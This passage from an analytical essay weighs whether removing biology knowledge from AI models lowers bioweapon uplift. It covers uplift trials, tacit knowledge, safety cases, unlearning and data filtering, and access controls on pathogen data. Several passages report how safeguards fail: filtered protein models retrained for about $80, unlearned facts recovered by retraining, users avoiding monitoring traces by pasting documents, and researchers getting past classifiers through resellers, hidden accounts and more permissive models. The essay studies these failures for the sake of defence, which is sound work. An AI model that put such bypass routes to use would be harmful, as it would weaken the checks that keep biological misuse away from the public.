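successes / group = (workable plans / group) × (successes / workable plans)

original count: 12/77 = 56/77 × 12/56

new count: 12/77 = 29/77 × 12/29

Both counts give the same result, 15.6%. In the original count, most people had a workable plan but few could carry it out. In the new one, fewer than two in five had a workable plan, but those who did had a fair chance of success. The difference matters for predicting what better advice would achieve. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, the original count suggests about 13 would have succeeded, hardly more than the actual 12, while the new count suggests about 25.

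That second estimate is probably too high. People who choose carefully at a computer may also work more carefully by hand, so those with bad plans might have failed more often than the others even with good plans. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as an upper bound on the hands-on success rate. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with workable plans failed.

It is also hard to say how many of the bad plans were the models' fault. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice, and they did worse when questions were vague or badly worded. Some participants may have ignored good advice. But this kind of planning requires no physical skill, so a language model ought to be useful for it. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people completed the task without a model, so whatever good advice the models gave did not put their users ahead.

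Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poor prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This forecast is reasonable, but it is based on the models giving better advice, and no one has yet repeated the trial to see what novices can do with that advice.

The reanalysis makes removal look somewhat more worthwhile, because a model's knowledge would hardly have mattered if manual skill had been the main barrier. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a model with its biology removed might keep giving bad advice after intact models had improved. However, an agent can use ordinary biology software for this kind of planning, so a model with some of its biology removed might still manage if it can run the right program. Beam completed a similar design task in most of its attempts with such software,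 and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained most on a task of this sort.

### Tacit knowledge

People who doubt that AI will make biological weapons much easier to build often point to tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past weapons programmes struggled even with money and access to published science, because important skills stayed with particular people and teams. The laboratory trial gives this view some support. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants valued YouTube so highly because skills like keeping cells uncontaminated or judging their health by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

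Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They cite earlier research that divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't, or that is hard to find.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill.
- Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group of people who work together.

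Jia and colleagues instead rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object to counting basic skills as part of that barrier, given that about 131,500 people in the United States earned degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone.

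Their conclusion depends on the claim that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills. This claim is the main point of disagreement, and it is difficult to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous. The number of graduates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most students learn with teachers and classmates, whom someone working in secret doesn't have.

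The laboratory trial tested people without teachers, and its results support each side on different skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which surprised the researchers because people normally learn this from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Yet only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though the laboratory gave them equipment and materials that supply controls might otherwise have kept from them. Participants had only eight weeks, however, and a determined person could continue for longer.

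Expert judgement also remains difficult for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents what experiment to do next, giving them only the information that the scientists had at the time. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratories' decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

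A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. The test is small, with each agent attempting each task once, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one. Still, it suggests that someone with enough training to give such hints could get much more out of a model than a novice can. Righetti notes in the post for METR that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in original research.

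Removal would affect the three kinds of tacit knowledge differently. A model has no muscle memory to remove, but it may have learned some weak tacit knowledge from scattered remarks in papers and online discussions. If a developer removes that knowledge, a search engine may not easily restore it, because no single page sets it out. Removing it could therefore reduce a model's help by more than an open-book test would show. A filter is also most likely to miss this kind of knowledge, since a passing remark about why an experiment failed may contain none of the terms on a keyword list.

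### The missing comparison

None of these trials included a model whose biology knowledge had been removed. As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to compare people using such a model with people using the intact version when both groups can search the internet. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered models in an open-book test, but the test had no human users.

A suitable trial would need three groups, one with the internet alone, one with the internet and the intact model, and one with the internet and the altered model. Both versions of the model would need the same refusal training, or the trial might end up measuring differences in refusals. The result could then be expressed as the share of uplift that removal takes away:

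share removed = (P_intact − P_altered) / (P_intact − P_internet)

Suppose a trial produced the same scores as the virology troubleshooting test: 27.7% for people with the intact model and 5.1% for people with only the internet. If people with the altered model scored 16.4%, removing the knowledge would have eliminated half of the uplift, whereas a score of 27% would mean it had eliminated almost none of it.

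The intact model must provide clear uplift for removal to have anything to reduce. This rules out the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which couldn't hold a conversation or use tools. It also makes a laboratory trial a poor place to start. Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one at the usual significance level. The Active Site trial had about 77 in each group and cost $1.9 million. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. However, a third group would still need its own participants.

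Computer-based tasks are more practical because some already show large differences between people with and without access to models. Researchers could also record whether each participant used the model to find a document, explain it or correct a mistake, and compare how much removing the hazardous knowledge weakened each kind of help. Obtaining the models may be the hardest part, since a developer would have to train a capable model twice or have a reliable unlearning method.

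## What removal can contribute to a safety argument

No published trial has measured how much removing hazardous knowledge reduces uplift, but developers still have to decide whether a model is safe to release. They can justify the decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm (an inability case), or accept that it is and argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing it (a control case).

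Removal seems suited to an inability case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The example relies on refusal training, which anyone with the weights can undo. Removal would support the case better, but removed knowledge can return, so a developer may have to make a weaker claim.

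### Four claims and the evidence they need

A developer could base any of four claims on removal, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system cannot help with the hazardous task | Skilled attackers fail even when they retrain the model, give it documents and tools, and combine these methods |
| The model cannot help without outside sources | The model fails closed-book tests, including indirect questions, and still fails after training on other material |
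| The system helps more slowly or less reliably | People using the altered model take longer or fail more often than people using the intact one, with the same internet access |
| Misuse leaves more traces | Monitors catch more misuse of the altered model without flagging many more legitimate users |

Public evidence is mostly against the claim that a filtered system cannot help at all. Filtered models did well in open-book tests, and Maiwald and colleagues cheaply retrained filtered protein models. Their results also show that filtering can have uneven effects. In their largest model, one virus family accounted for about 77.5% of the measured loss in predicting viral protein sequences. In a separate test of predicting mutation effects, performance on some other families hardly changed. A developer would therefore need evidence for each hazard, since a filter can lower the overall score while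 barely reducing a particular danger.

The claim that a model cannot help without outside sources has better support, at least for small filtered models. But in 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested unlearned models using independent facts, so that learning some would not help a model guess the rest. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. On three of their four datasets, no unlearning method came close to halving the model's accuracy after this retraining, which means much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

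The fourth dataset consisted of randomly generated birthdays. After Deeb and Roger corrected an error in it, unlearning did seem to remove the facts. The model had learned these birthdays in brief extra training, whereas it had learned the other facts during its original training. Roger therefore suspects that tests on invented facts overstate how well unlearning works. Benchmarks such as AUBench, which uses invented authors, may have this problem.

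### Putting a value on delay

A developer who claims only that removal slows people down needs a way to relate the delay to risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one for refusals, classifiers and account bans. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then combines the result with two estimates. One is p(t), the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time t on an attempt. The other is w(t), the share of would-be attackers willing to spend that long. The overall chance of success is

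P = Σ w(t) × p(t)

The same method could work for removal if the red team used the altered model with a search engine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of would-be attackers give up after a month and 20% persist for a year. With the intact model, 2% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, so P = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If removal lowers those rates to 0.5% and 8%, P falls to 2.0%. Three-quarters of the reduction comes from people who give up after a month, which illustrates why delay may be valuable even when a determined person can overcome it. Subtracting the success rate of people with no model from the new P would give the remaining uplift.

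The estimates are the weak point. Clymer and colleagues would get several of them by surveying experts, and forecasters were often far off in predicting the results of the laboratory trial in biology.

### Traces

Rathi and Radford expect filtered models to be easier to monitor because they have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject. The provider can also watch for signs in an agent's searches and the documents it opens. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, recommends separate monitoring for agents because warning signs may be spread across tool calls, code and data access.

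A user can avoid leaving many of these traces by searching elsewhere and pasting the documents into the prompt. The provider would still see the pasted text, which may be easier to recognise as hazardous than a short question. To support a claim that removal makes misuse easier to detect, a developer would have to run the same misuse attempts on the model with and without the removal and compare how many the monitors catch.

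### Whether removal is worth doing

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that removal cannot control what a model produces and that developers need to filter inputs and outputs. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, makes a similar argument on practical grounds. Anthropic considered filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data. According to Wei, removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, while removing enough to matter would probably have removed a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Wei also expects data filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research. Anthropic chose to rely on classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

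Wei gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how carefully Anthropic filtered or how it tested the results. But the argument about research is strong for agents. A classifier that reliably stopped an agent from using hazardous documents would probably also stop it from stating the same facts from memory, so removal would add little.

However, classifiers miss some harmful exchanges. If one misses 5% of them and the altered model can still help in 60% of those it misses, users get help in 3% of harmful exchanges instead of 5%. The real benefit could be smaller, because people who are good at getting past a classifier may also be good at finding the missing documents.

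Roger argues that removing information from the weights is worthwhile even though a model could rediscover some of it. Some knowledge is very hard to work out from scratch. A model may be able to work out the rest, but only by reasoning at length, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could notice. Roger is concerned about both misuse and AI systems that might act against their developers, and a system that lacks certain knowledge would be easier to control. Roger also accepts that more abilities will become impossible to usefully remove as models improve.

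Much of the policy literature treats each safeguard as one layer among several. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that people can run open models without company oversight, and that no single intervention will close the gaps this creates. RAND published a plan in August 2026 with nine overlapping defences, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The plan covers only catastrophes at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, and its hardest measures would take more than four years to build. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends layers outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because an agent may bypass the safeguards inside a biological tool.

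Removal still has to be shown to be a useful layer, and it has a drawback that some other layers avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that limiting a model's capabilities makes it less useful and can conflict with a company's commercial aims. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a similar problem with models that refuse too much, which can hinder clinicians, students and researchers. A company can lift refusals for a hospital that needs the information, but it can't restore removed knowledge as easily.

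Newer training methods could reduce this drawback. Maiwald and colleagues describe work on confining hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model's weights during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the full model for trusted users. This would answer much of the objection from biology and medicine, provided that vetting is quick and that ordinary doctors and students don't need the removed knowledge.

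### Closed and open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can combine removal with control over the model's sources. It can log searches, block websites, restrict tools, and give vetted users access to a separate database. Evidence that the model cannot help without outside sources is useful in that setting, because the company decides which sources the model can reach. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how such vetting might work for biological tools. It covers how risky each tool is, who counts as a legitimate user, and how to verify them.

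The company can also correct its mistakes. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe depends on the developer noticing a rise in risk and responding within about a month, if necessary by restricting access. Developers of open-weight models cannot respond this way because nobody can recall a model once it is public, as the University of Oxford noted in its announcement about *Deep Ignorance*. They also can't see what users search for or which tools they connect to the model.

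Removal is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, since it is one of the few safeguards that remain after release. It also has to support a stronger claim, because users can retrain the model and give it any document they like. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release weights openly. The protein results make filtering a poor justification by itself. Retraining the largest protein model took about $80 of computing, which even a novice could afford, defined by Clymer and colleagues as someone with less than $30,000 to spend.

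The remaining obstacles are technical skill and suitable training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may help people restore capabilities that developers filtered out, so data may soon be the only obstacle left.

### Controlling the data at its source

If hazardous data isn't openly available, an agent can't find it by searching and an attacker can't use it to retrain a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each successive level.

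| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The great majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Data that shows the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
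| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

In the secure environments, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, researchers could not take out the raw weights of models they had trained. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal.

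Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data is a good point of control because computing power and code are widely available, while new biological data takes money and expertise to produce. They add that controlling the data an attacker would need for retraining would make it safer to release models openly. Such controls address the main weakness of filtering, which is that anyone who has the missing data can train the model on it.

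However, the proposal covers only newly created data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. The levels also apply mainly to datasets for training biological models. Language models learn mostly from papers, textbooks and laboratory guides, so a search agent would still find nearly everything it can find now.

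Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. They acknowledge that some models predict, from genetic sequences alone, how well a virus will survive and spread. If models can infer a virus's traits from less sensitive data, the levels would need to be revised. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, likewise urges governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* is sympathetic to such controls, but objects that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm that they would cause a meaningful delay.

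A scientist at the University of Virginia warns in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that restricting data could delay the response to a new outbreak. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of that data might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant this one would be. An exemption that began automatically with any new human outbreak would avoid the delay, but it would also open some hazardous data after false alarms.

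### Novices and trained scientists

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model deprives novices of explanations and corrections that a trained scientist can often do without. The scientist may mainly want a model to speed up their work.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

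In one case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers then switched to other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, classifiers restricted a researcher working on a dangerous virus to two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

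The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application about a virus in roughly an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the findings might also help someone strengthen one. The last two involved toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of that work through.

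None of these cases tested removal, but they suggest it would have done little to stop the scientists, who asked for help with writing, planning and analysis. A model with gaps in its knowledge of viruses could still do much of that work. The researcher limited to weaker models did get less help, but those models are weaker at everything, so removing hazardous facts from a strong model might not have the same effect. On the platform, a customer who notices that one developer has removed the knowledge can also switch to another developer's model.

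Removal is more likely to hinder novices, who also concern many experts. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's plan similarly distinguishes between lone attackers, whom cutting off information and materials may stop, and state programmes, which governments mostly have to deter.

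Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably infer a scientist's intentions from technical questions. This is a good reason to consider who the user is as well as what they ask. But several of the scientists reached Claude through resellers or accounts that hid their identity, and the platform's operator returned within days of a ban. The operator also used a service that retained no data, which hid the researchers' questions. Trusted access will work only if the checks are much harder to evade. Someone also has to keep the extra traces for them to be useful.

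### What developers and laws require

Language model developers commonly filter their training data, but the companies discussed here do not rely on that alone. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's risk report covers safeguards including classifiers, monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. On *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a discussion thread by one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, one participant worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another asked which companies, since developers of open models had published little about filtering.

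Developers of open biological models come closest to relying on data filtering alone. Maiwald and colleagues call it the safeguard of choice for these models. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also say that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse, but they question how well it works.

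In the United States, excluding this data is voluntary. Pannu told Axios in February 2026 that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some made their best guess. *Anthropic report*, a commentary by the physician Gounder (2026), notes that other safeguards are voluntary too, including Anthropic's actions in the September cases. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set binding rules that cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The rules would control who can obtain new pathogen data, but would not require a developer to filter the data it already has.
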